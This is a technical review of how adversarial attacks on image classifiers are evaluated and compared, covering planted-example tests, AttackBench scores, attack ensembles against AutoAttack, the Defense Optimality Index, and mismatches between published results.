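Every outer point is now an adversarial example for x, so an attack that finds none has missed one that exists. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything in it that hinders the attack still does. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original ones, because very large or small scores can make weak attacks fail.

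The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images and clearly outperforms random guessing. Guessing might do equally well if the planted examples are easy to hit, so the evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack made queries. Adding inner points or moving the new boundary closer to the outer points makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that rate on any version, it fails the test.

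They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that later attacks had broken or that they broke themselves. Eleven evaluations failed. Two of these concerned defences that nobody had broken before:

- For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics, which should stay fixed after training, change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
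- For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack had ignored the detector. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% on the test and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts. In the second, it must find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

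Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. The test can't detect this error because its two-class model classifies every original image correctly, so its predicted labels match the true ones. For the other defence, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

The test can also fail an attack that is good enough to break a defence. Four of the 13 improved attacks scored below 95%, although all of them greatly reduced robust accuracy. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a stronger attack, and passing is only a minimum requirement.

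### Tuning every attack to the same standard

An attack can pass all these tests and still have poor settings for a particular model. Brendel and colleagues found that choosing one setting for all models, instead of one per model, made the Carlini–Wagner attack's results 16% worse but had no effect on their own attack. A tuned copy of Carlini–Wagner could therefore look like a new and better attack when compared with an untuned copy. Comparing a tuned new attack with untuned baselines has the same flaw, because nobody can tell how much of the lead comes from the method.

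Running a baseline attack with its default settings isn't enough. Researchers chose those settings using earlier models, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the settings may work badly on a new defence.

When Brendel and colleagues searched for good settings, they ran Carlini–Wagner up to 480 times per image and SparseFool five times, all with the same setting. If that setting was a bad choice for SparseFool, the search would not have corrected it. Attacks don't need equal numbers of settings, since some have more to tune than others.

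The evaluator must also decide whether to choose settings separately for each image or once for the whole dataset. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues did both, and the choice changed which attack had the smaller median:

| Network and norm | Attack | Best setting for each image | One setting for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained, ℓ0 | Brendel–Bethge | 8 | 152 |
| | FMN | 9 | 33 |
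| MNIST, undefended, ℓ2 | DDN | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| | FMN | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ℓ2 | DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Choosing a setting for each image helped Brendel–Bethge enormously under ℓ0. Under ℓ2 it helped FMN much more than DDN, which hardly needed it.

Taking the best result for each image is legitimate and gives a tighter bound on the model's robustness, but it can make several runs look like one very good attack. Suppose one setting gives perturbation sizes of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 on five images, and another gives 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Each setting has a median of 3, but the best results for each image are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, which have a median of 1.

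The compute used for such a result therefore includes all the runs, even those that contributed nothing. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues list their medians at 1,000 queries, which is the length of one run, but the per-image figures come from 10 to 16 runs. The settings they describe add up to 12,000 steps per image for FMN and 6,000 for DDN. FMN's small ℓ2 lead in the per-image column may be partly due to those extra steps.

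When Scionis and colleagues combine attacks, all runs share one limit on total model passes. Their selection procedure adds passes where each one brings the largest improvement. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because longer runs rarely find anything better.

When comparing methods at a fixed amount of computation, it is cleaner to choose the settings on separate images. In an ImageNet experiment, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues chose step sizes for FMN and PGD on 20 images and then tested both attacks on 1,000 others. They tried six step sizes for PGD and four for FMN, so PGD, the baseline, had more options. FMN did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. But with only 20 images for tuning, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so either attack could have ended up with a poor step size by chance.

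Researchers can also deliberately favor the baselines when tuning. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, uses the same settings for its own method on every dataset and network but adjusted settings for the competing methods. If the new method still performs better, unequal tuning is unlikely to be the reason. The same approach would work for attacks.

### SparseFool's identical scores

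Some faults are visible in a finished table of results. In Brendel and colleagues' untargeted ℓ0 comparison, SparseFool, a version of DeepFool meant to change few pixels, has a median of exactly 1.00000 on five different models. These figures appear to be shares of the pixel values, so 1.00000 would be the worst possible score and mean that the attack changed every value. Five models are very unlikely to produce that score independently to five decimal places.

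SparseFool's ℓ1 results are also odd. On three of the models, its median perturbation is large, equivalent to changing each pixel value by an average of nearly half the brightness range. In the targeted comparison, the table has dashes instead of numbers for SparseFool.

Brendel and colleagues say in the captions that SparseFool and the saliency-map attack, JSMA, did not always find enough adversarial examples for an overall score. This explains the dashes, which presumably stand for infinite medians. It explains the 1.00000 entries only if the code recorded each failure as the largest possible distance. It doesn't explain why the undefended ResNet-50 column is blank for every ℓ0 and ℓ1 attack, including their own. Perhaps they never ran those experiments.

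Someone who gets such a result should run the attack on an undefended model with an unlimited budget, check that the images use the pixel range the code expects, and try other settings. If the attack still fails, they should report its failure rate in the table instead of a distance that looks like a measurement. Until someone runs these checks on SparseFool, its entries are weak evidence of how it compares with Brendel–Bethge. The JSMA results are more informative. On Madry's MNIST network, JSMA changes a median of 179 pixels, compared with 56 for Brendel–Bethge.

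## Scoring attacks against the best result known for each input

The Carlini–Wagner attack's median ℓ2 size of 3.24 on the adversarially trained MNIST network overstated the network's robustness, since another attack reached 1.15. Neither a median nor a success rate measures how far an attack is from the best possible result. Measuring that requires the true minimum perturbation for each input, which nobody can compute for most networks. AttackBench instead compares each attack with the best-known distances, the sizes of the smallest perturbations that any attack in its pool found for each input.

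### Deriving the score

The first step is to take the minimum over all attacks a, separately for each input:

d_best(x) = min over a of d_a(x)

The robustness curve built from the best result known for each input can lie below every attack's own curve. If one attack finds perturbations of size 1 and 3 on two images and another finds 3 and 1, their curves are identical, but the smallest known size is 1 for both images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes this curve as a lower envelope of the attacks' curves, so its description is slightly misleading.

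The second step is to measure the area under each attack's robustness curve, from a budget of 0 to ε₀, the largest best-known distance. An input counts as correctly classified until the budget reaches its perturbation size, so the area is an average:

area_a = ∫₀^ε₀ ρ_a(ε) dε = mean over all inputs of min(d_a(x), ε₀)

This is the mean perturbation size with every value above ε₀, including failures, replaced by ε₀. A smaller area means a stronger attack.

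Areas from different models aren't comparable, because models differ in clean accuracy and in how large a perturbation they withstand. The last step therefore rescales the area. An attack that finds nothing leaves accuracy at its clean value ρ(0) over the whole range, and its area is a box of size ρ(0) · ε₀. The score is the part of the box that the attack removes, divided by the part that the best-known distances remove:

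score = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area_a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area_best)

It runs from 0 for an attack that finds nothing within the range to 1 for one that matches every best-known distance. Inputs that the model misclassifies from the start add nothing to the box or the areas, so they have no effect. (The formula that Cinà and colleagues print has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ(0), but their text describes clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues write it that way.)

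Here is the calculation for the nine-input example, where ρ(0) = 1 and ε₀ = 0.9. The last three columns show how far each perturbation is below 0.9.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Best known | A: below 0.9 by | B: below 0.9 by | Best known: below 0.9 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
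| 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 3.00 | 2.95 | 3.55 |

The areas are 0.567 for A, 0.572 for B and 0.506 for the best-known distances. A's score is (0.9 − 0.567)/(0.9 − 0.506), or 3.00/3.55, which is about 0.845. B's score is 2.95/3.55, or about 0.831.

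Of the other measures, the median and the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 clearly favored A, while the mean over successes and the success rate at 0.7 clearly favored B. A near tie is a reasonable summary, since each attack is better on about half of the inputs. The score also shows that both attacks could be improved, and that running both and keeping the smaller perturbation for each input would gain about 15 points over A alone.

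### Reading a score

A score of 84.5% doesn't mean that the perturbations are 15.5% too large. With m for the mean best-known distance over correctly classified inputs and perturbations capped at ε₀, the average excess is

(1 − score) · (ε₀/m − 1)

For attack A this is 12%. If the hardest image needs five times the average distance, a score of 95% means the perturbations are 20% too large on average. A difference of one or two points near the top of a ranking can therefore matter more than it seems to.

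Input 9, the hardest input, sets the range for all the others, but it adds zero to every total because its best-known distance equals ε₀. Failing on it therefore doesn't lower A's score. If B had needed a perturbation of 3 on input 9 instead of 0.9, the range would extend to 3, and A's large perturbations on inputs 7 and 8 would count in full. The scores would become 0.929 for A and 0.970 for B, so B would overtake A by doing worse on one input. A larger test set doesn't remove this problem, since a single image still sets the range, so it helps to check whether the ranking stays the same without the few hardest images.

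### Which attacks lead in AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average score over all models for a dataset, weighting each model equally. These are the three leading attacks for each norm, each in its best implementation. "Targeted APGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, five models | ImageNet, four models |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
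| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted APGD 94.8% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, targeted APGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1%, BIM 97.3% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, BIM 94.6% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

APGD was designed for fixed perturbation budgets, but with a search over budgets it performs about as well as attacks that minimize the perturbation directly.

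The ℓ0 lead is the widest, but the ℓ0 pool is also the smallest, with only six implementations compared with 42 for ℓ2. A score of 99.8% means that σ-zero itself found nearly all of the best-known distances. It clearly beats the other five, but this is weak evidence that its perturbations are close to the true minimum. (Cinà, Pintor and Biggio, who worked on AttackBench, are also among σ-zero's inventors.)

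The averages depend heavily on the choice of models, as the ℓ2 results for individual CIFAR-10 models in Cinà and colleagues' extended version show:

| Model | DDN | APGD | ALMA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Adversarial training against unseen attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2% | 92.8% | 37.6% | 1.2% |
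| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Average | 92.9% | 92.9% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

DDN and APGD tie only on this set of five models. Without the certified defence, APGD would lead by 95.8% to 93.9%, and without the defence that obscures gradients, DDN would lead by 95.3% to 92.9%. FAB's poor average comes almost entirely from the gradient-obscuring defence, and FAB would rank above APGD if the benchmark left that defence out. ALMA has a low average but the highest score of any attack on the last model. For someone testing a similar model, the results on that model are more useful than the overall ranking.

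Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the leading attacks share. Almost all of them rescale the gradient or use only part of its information, such as the signs, so step length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. Adam and momentum appear only occasionally. These patterns are suggestive, but the attacks differ in many other ways, so identifying which features cause the good results would require an experiment that changes one component at a time.

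### Assembling a set of attacks

No attack in AttackBench averages a score of 100%, so a combination can do better than any single attack. Running the whole pool on every new model would take far too long, so Scionis and colleagues choose a subset of attacks that comes as close as possible to the best-known distances within a limit on total model passes.

They started with seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, its relative PDGD, and their own APGDmin. Not every attack supports every norm. They ran each attack for 500 steps, or up to 1,000 passes, and recorded the best distance every ten passes, so they also had the results of shorter runs without repeating the attack. They also ran versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the attack allowed it, versions with five random starting points.

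The selection is greedy, which means that it always takes the best immediate improvement and never reverses a choice. It starts with no attacks. At each step it considers adding an attack or extending one already in the set, in units of 100 passes, and calculates

gain = (new average score − old average score) / added passes

The procedure repeatedly makes the change with the largest gain until it runs out of passes or no change helps. Random restarts can receive passes only if the ordinary version of the attack is in the set. A run aimed at a less likely class can't receive more passes than one aimed at a more likely class.

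A greedy choice isn't always the best one. Suppose attack A from the nine-input example needs 1,000 passes and attack B needs 800. B has the higher score per pass, so the procedure selects it first. With a limit of 1,800 passes, it then adds A and reaches a score of 1. With a limit of 1,000, too few passes remain for A, and the procedure stops at 0.831, although A alone would have scored 0.845. Small steps of 100 passes make such losses less likely.

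Scionis and colleagues saved the selected sets at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the cheapest and extend the same runs later. The 12,000 passes are divided as follows, including restarts and targeted runs:

| Norm | Passes per attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
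| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGDmin 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN, which came first under ℓ2 in AttackBench, gets no passes, while ALMA gets a quarter of the total. An attack adds to the set by finding smaller perturbations than the others on some images, so a reliable attack that rarely does this adds little. The two benchmarks also use different models, so the comparison isn't exact.

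### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues chose the sets using 17 models (12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet) and tested them on 13 held-out models (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet). The average scores on the 17 models and the 13 held-out models differ by less than 0.4 points for every norm and set size, so the procedure did not merely fit the models used to choose the sets.

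This test is weaker than it sounds because nine of the 13 held-out models come from a research paper or code collection that also supplied a training model. The results show that the sets work on new models of familiar kinds, but the sets could still fail against a defence built on a different principle.

The table gives average scores on the held-out models, followed by the number of models on which the 12,000-pass set did at least as well as AutoAttack. (AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version.)

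| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack's scores are approximate because its curve joins its accuracies at ten budgets with straight lines. These budgets are the usual one and nine percentiles of the best-known distances.

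Where a robustness curve flattens towards the right, a straight line between two points lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The error is small between closely spaced points: on an exponential curve, a line from 20% accuracy to 10% overstates the area under that stretch by about 4%. The error could be larger in the tail. If the last measured accuracy were 10% and a straight line ran from there to the end of the range, AutoAttack's score could fall by about two points on an exponential curve measured with 1,000 images. The actual loss must often be much smaller, since AutoAttack scores above 99% on most models under ℓ∞, but even a smaller loss could matter because the average gaps in the table are only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

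The accuracies at the usual budget need no interpolation, so they are a better check. They confirm the advantage under ℓ2, where the 12,000-pass set lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy, the 4,000-pass set 16.8% and the 12,000-pass set 15.5%. The average advantage under ℓ1 was 0.6 points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly better at this budget.

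AutoAttack can also need less computation at the usual ℓ∞ budget, because it stops working on an image as soon as it succeeds. It averaged from 192 passes per image on the weakest held-out model to 6,691 on one of the strongest. AutoAttack is still a sensible choice for measuring a single ℓ∞ accuracy at that budget, but the new sets are better for a whole curve or for ℓ2.

### Ranking models with the Defense Optimality Index

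Scionis and colleagues apply the same idea to models. For each input, they take the largest perturbation size that any model in the pool withstood, as measured by the 12,000-pass set:

d_def(x) = max over models f of d(x; f)

These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every input as the best real model on that input. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is a ratio of two areas:

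DOI(f) = area under f's robustness curve / area under the imaginary model's curve

Both areas extend to the largest distance in d_def, so the calculation doesn't cut off any perturbation. If the attacks succeed on every input, each area is a mean perturbation size, with initial errors counted as zero. The denominator is the same for all models, so ranking them by the DOI is then the same as ranking them by mean perturbation size. It also shares the mean's weakness of depending strongly on the inputs with the largest perturbations.

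Suppose fooling model F takes perturbations of 0, 2, 6 and 8 on four images, and fooling model G takes 3, 3, 4 and 4. The imaginary model's values are 3, 3, 6 and 8, so F's DOI is 16/20, or 80%, and G's is 14/20, or 70%. Yet at a budget of 2, F classifies only half of the images correctly and G classifies all of them correctly, so G is the better choice for someone who expects only small perturbations.

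The same thing happens with real models whose curves cross. In the CIFAR-10 pair with robust accuracies of 71.1% and 58.9% at the usual ℓ2 budget, the model with the lower accuracy has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% compared with 59.5%. In the ImageNet pair with 53.9% and 45.2% at the usual ℓ∞ budget, the DOIs are almost equal, 75.0% and 74.1%. The index doesn't require choosing a budget, but it also doesn't show that one model is much better at the budget most people use. Scionis and colleagues advise considering which part of the curve matters for the application.

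The DOI is more useful for showing how robustness varies between norms. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A network trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranks first under ℓ1 and third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, three networks from one research group are in the top four under every norm.

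With sets of different sizes, an evaluator can also reject a weak model early. Extra passes can't raise a robustness curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 passes can't change the order. Scionis and colleagues show such a case under ℓ∞. The rejection is final only for this set of attacks, because a new attack could still lower the established model's curve.

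### What changes with the pool

When developers submit a new attack's results, AttackBench updates the best-known distances and recalculates every score. The scores of older attacks can therefore change even though their perturbations haven't.

In the nine-input example, suppose a third attack lowers the best-known distance for input 9 from 0.9 to 0.75 and improves no other input. The largest best-known distance is now 0.8, on input 8, so the range becomes shorter. A's score rises from 0.845 to 0.893 and B's falls from 0.831 to 0.768. A's lead over B grows from 1.4 points to 12.5 because the third attack did better on one image.

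On a single model, a new attack can change the order of two old ones only by changing the range, because both scores have the same denominator. In an average over several models, it can also change the order because each model's denominator changes by a different amount. A published score should therefore come with a list of the attacks and models used to compute it, and preferably with the perturbation sizes themselves, which stay the same when new attacks are added.

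The DOI has a similar problem. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, one model's index rose from 60.8% with the 4,000-pass set to 64.6% with the 12,000-pass set, although its measured distances can't have grown. The ratio went up because the extra passes lowered the imaginary model's distances by a larger proportion than this model's. There is one ranking for each combination of norm and dataset, and six of the eight still kept the same order for all three sets.

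Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their reference pool to keep results comparable, but the reference becomes outdated. A later attack that finds smaller perturbations than any in the pool could score above 100%.

More seriously, these scores cannot reveal a weakness that all the attacks share. If the pool contains only one attack, that attack scores 100% by definition, however large its perturbations are. If every attack misses the closest adversarial examples on some defence, the best-known distances are too large and the leading attacks still score close to 100%.

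Yu, Gao and Xu studied defences that combine several networks, trained so that an adversarial example for one is less likely to fool the others, and found that leading attacks made these defences look considerably more robust than they were. A benchmark made up of those attacks would have ranked them but not shown that all of them were too weak.

In AttackBench, the best-known distances for one model, which makes up a fifth of every CIFAR-10 average, are probably above the true minimum, perhaps well above it. The model's defence obscures gradients and is known to be vulnerable to attacks that don't use them, but the pool contains only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their pool and suggest adding black-box attacks, which would require a common way to count queries and model passes.

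A pool of published attacks also covers only a small part of what is possible. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) broke existing attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Adding variants makes it less likely that every attack in the pool has the same weakness, but recombined attacks can still inherit one from their components. Two independent checks are to compare the pool's results with the true minimum perturbation on networks small enough for an exact solver to find it, and to run a new attack designed for the particular defence.

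## Comparing numbers taken from different papers

AttackBench's scores compare attacks that one team ran on the same models and images. Readers more often have tables from two papers, each with its own models, images and counting rules. Whether those tables show which attack is better depends on how the experiments differed.

### What has to match

Two published perturbation sizes are directly comparable only if eight things match.

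| Condition | Typical mismatch | Effect on the reported perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | same architecture, different training | either way, often by a large factor |
| Test inputs | different samples, or only correctly classified images | either way by chance; leaving out misclassified images makes the median larger |
| Norm and scale | ℓ2 and ℓ∞; brightness up to 1 or up to 255 | a factor of 255 for the scale (none for ℓ0); no fixed factor between norms |
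| Attacker's access | gradients, probabilities or only labels | more access makes it smaller |
| Goal | targeted and untargeted | a targeted attack makes it larger |
| Failures and clean errors | leaving out failures; counting clean errors as zero | both make the median smaller |
| Cost | more steps, restarts or queries | more computation usually makes it smaller |
| Code version | another library, revision or default setting | a fault in the search makes it larger; a fault in the measurement can go either way |

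The weights are often hard to check because many papers identify a network only by a citation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite the same paper for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in two of their tables. Their attack's median ℓ2 perturbation size is 0.65 in one table and at least 1.04 in the other, so these are almost certainly different networks. They also use the label "R1" for three different networks.

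No formula converts a result from one norm to another, but there are limits. For an image with d values, the smallest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations satisfy

d*_∞ ≤ d*_2 ≤ √d · d*_∞

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. If a model's true median is 0.5 under ℓ2, its true median under ℓ∞ could be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.5 (about 2/255 to 128/255), which is too wide a range for ranking models.

Differences in access, goal and resources affect results in a predictable direction, so a comparison is still informative if they all put the winner at a disadvantage. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top label and its probability, then compared it with SignFlip, which uses only the label, in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. SignFlip mostly did better despite having less information, which is stronger evidence in its favour than a win with equal access would have been.

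A comparison shows little if its mismatches favour the attack that comes out ahead. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) compares an attack that sees only labels with white-box attacks. On ImageNet, they give a mean ℓ2 size of 0.96 for the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack and say that untargeted HopSkipJump performs comparably after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The difference in goals, which they state openly, matters a great deal. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. Their HopSkipJump figures are also medians, which a few very large perturbations would barely affect, while the Carlini–Wagner figure is a mean.

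### When only the cost differs

Suppose two papers report attacks on the same weights and inputs, in the same norm and with the same counting rules, but one attack used a hundred times as much computation as the other. The smaller median is still the tighter upper bound on the model's true median, because an adversarial example shows that the model fails at that distance no matter how long the search took.

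The distance to an adversarial example is also a valid upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation when the attack used only the model's predicted labels or was targeted. An evaluator can therefore use very different attacks to compute best-known distances.

When two attacks run for different lengths of time, their results show which is more efficient only if one finds smaller perturbations in less time. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median perturbation of 1.68 for Carlini–Wagner in 5,402 seconds and 1.22 for ALMA in 13 seconds, so ALMA was more efficient in that experiment. If Carlini–Wagner had reached 1.10 instead, it would have given the tighter bound on robustness, but the results wouldn't show which attack finds smaller perturbations in equal time.

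If two papers use different random samples from the same test set, the comparison also has to allow for sampling error. If their models have different weights, neither paper's number is a bound for the other paper's model.

### Giving every attack the same surrogate models

Differences in access are easy to overlook when comparing black-box attacks, because attacks that query the target in the same way may start with different resources. Tashiro and colleagues introduced ODS-RGF, which uses gradients from surrogate models (networks the attacker already has) to choose promising query directions. In their comparison, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

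Suya and colleagues asked how well Square Attack would do with the same surrogates. Their hybrid first creates adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the target. It then runs Square Attack only on the images for which this fails. They followed Tashiro and colleagues' setup, with four surrogates:

| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
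| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of transfer and Square Attack | yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal access, the older method needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did, and it succeeded slightly more often.

Most of the saving must come from images that need hardly any queries. If each transferred image takes one query and the others take Square Attack's usual 2,317, an average of 117 means that about 95% of the images transferred. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ODS-RGF's search is better than Square Attack's on the remaining 5%. It does show that the original comparison couldn't separate the benefit of the new search from that of having surrogates. Suya and other colleagues had also published a similar hybrid strategy before ODS-RGF appeared.

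### DDN and ALMA

DDN shares first place in AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10, and ALMA is far behind. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median perturbation size of 1.53 for DDN and 1.22 for ALMA on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so DDN's median was about 25% larger.

The rankings of ALMA and DDN are less contradictory than they look, because ALMA's low average comes mostly from two of AttackBench's five models. On the model most like the network in question, which also combines adversarial training with data augmentation, ALMA scores higher than DDN (98.4% versus 96.6%).

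The size of the gap is harder to explain. With the formula from the previous section for converting a score into an average excess, DDN's mean perturbation on that AttackBench model could be 25% larger than ALMA's only if the hardest image needed about 19 times the average distance. The gap is also unusual among Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' own results. These are their medians for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks:

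| Network | DDN | ALMA | DDN compared with ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on DDN's examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 3% larger |
| Augustin and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3% larger |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 1.04 | 1.06 | 2% smaller |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ResNet-18 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 7% larger |
| Trained on SuperDeepFool's examples | 1.02 | 1.06 | 4% smaller |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1.53 | 1.22 | 25% larger |

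For the last network, the table with the two medians lists running times, the architecture (the wide residual network WRN-28-10) and a citation. It omits the exact weights, the number of steps, the number of images and the share of failures. Elsewhere in the paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they ran DDN and ALMA for 100 and 1,000 steps and reported the better result.

Every attack took six to eight times as long on the robust network as on an undefended WRN-28-10. Carlini–Wagner took 7.4 times as long, and extra steps probably don't explain this, because it had already used 90,000 gradients on the undefended network, apparently its full allowance. Each step was therefore probably about seven times slower, which suggests that the robust network is much larger than the architecture in the caption. DDN took 8.1 times as long. It seems to have run for 100 steps on the undefended network,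 since its median there matches the one in another table that lists 100 gradients. If each step took seven times as long on the robust network, DDN's running time there also fits about 100 steps, not 1,000.

AttackBench gave DDN about 1,000 steps, so run length may explain the disagreement. But it isn't an obvious explanation, because ALMA also did much worse with only 100 steps on a robust MNIST network. DDN's starting radius doesn't explain the gap, since the radius can grow from 1 to 1.5 within nine steps.

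The effect of rounding is also too small. Rounding every value of a CIFAR-10 image to a whole brightness step adds an error with an ℓ2 size of about 0.06. This error is nearly at a right angle to the perturbation, so it would increase a size of 1.22 only to about 1.222. A faulty reimplementation of DDN also seems less likely than usual, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues thank Jérôme Rony, who co-invented both attacks, for providing code and models.

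Nothing published so far shows whether DDN performs poorly on this network or was run with unsuitable settings. Running both attacks on the exact weights for 100 and 1,000 steps, and saving the distance for every image, would probably answer this. Until then, it's reasonable to conclude that ALMA can beat DDN on some adversarially trained networks, but not that it usually does so by 25%.

### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

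Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both use only the model's predicted labels. Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the image misclassified. HopSkipJump finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, then tests random points around it. It uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class, takes a step that way, and searches for the boundary again. In round t, it tests 100√t random points.

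Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *L-AutoDA*, used both as baselines for an attack that a language model had written. These are the median ℓ2 sizes from the two papers for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 residual networks:

| Queries | Boundary, Chen | HopSkipJump, Chen | Boundary, Guo | HopSkipJump, Guo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | – | – |
| 2,500 | – | – | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
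| 10,000 | – | – | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | – |

Chen and colleagues don't list medians at 10,000 queries, but HopSkipJump's median was 0.21 at 5,000 queries and Boundary Attack's was 0.27 at 20,000. Unless one of the medians rose with more queries, HopSkipJump's was lower at 10,000. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Boundary Attack's median at 10,000 queries was less than half of HopSkipJump's.

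Both papers describe their experiments in some detail:

| | Chen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20-layer ResNet that they trained | ResNet-18 that they downloaded |
| Images | 1,000, all correctly classified | 1,000, with no mention of excluding errors |
| Starting point | the original blended with random noise until misclassified | ten misclassified images, shared by all attacks |
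| Boundary Attack | public code with its suggested settings | both step sizes 0.01, adaptation rate 1.5 |
| HopSkipJump | their own code, 100 random points at first | 100 random points at first, at most 10,000; source of the code not stated |

A difference in brightness scale can't explain the reversal because it would multiply both attacks' medians by the same number. A difference in the networks' robustness should also move both medians in the same direction. But at 5,000 queries, Boundary Attack's median is 60% smaller in the later paper, while HopSkipJump's is six times as large. Architecture made little difference in Chen and colleagues' tests, where HopSkipJump's median at 5,000 queries was 0.21 on the ResNet and 0.18 on a 121-layer DenseNet.

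The starting images are a more plausible cause, but some evidence points against this explanation. Chen and colleagues also started their targeted attacks from ordinary images, and HopSkipJump reached a median of 0.41 after 5,000 queries. This is a third of Guo and colleagues' untargeted median, although targeted attacks are harder.

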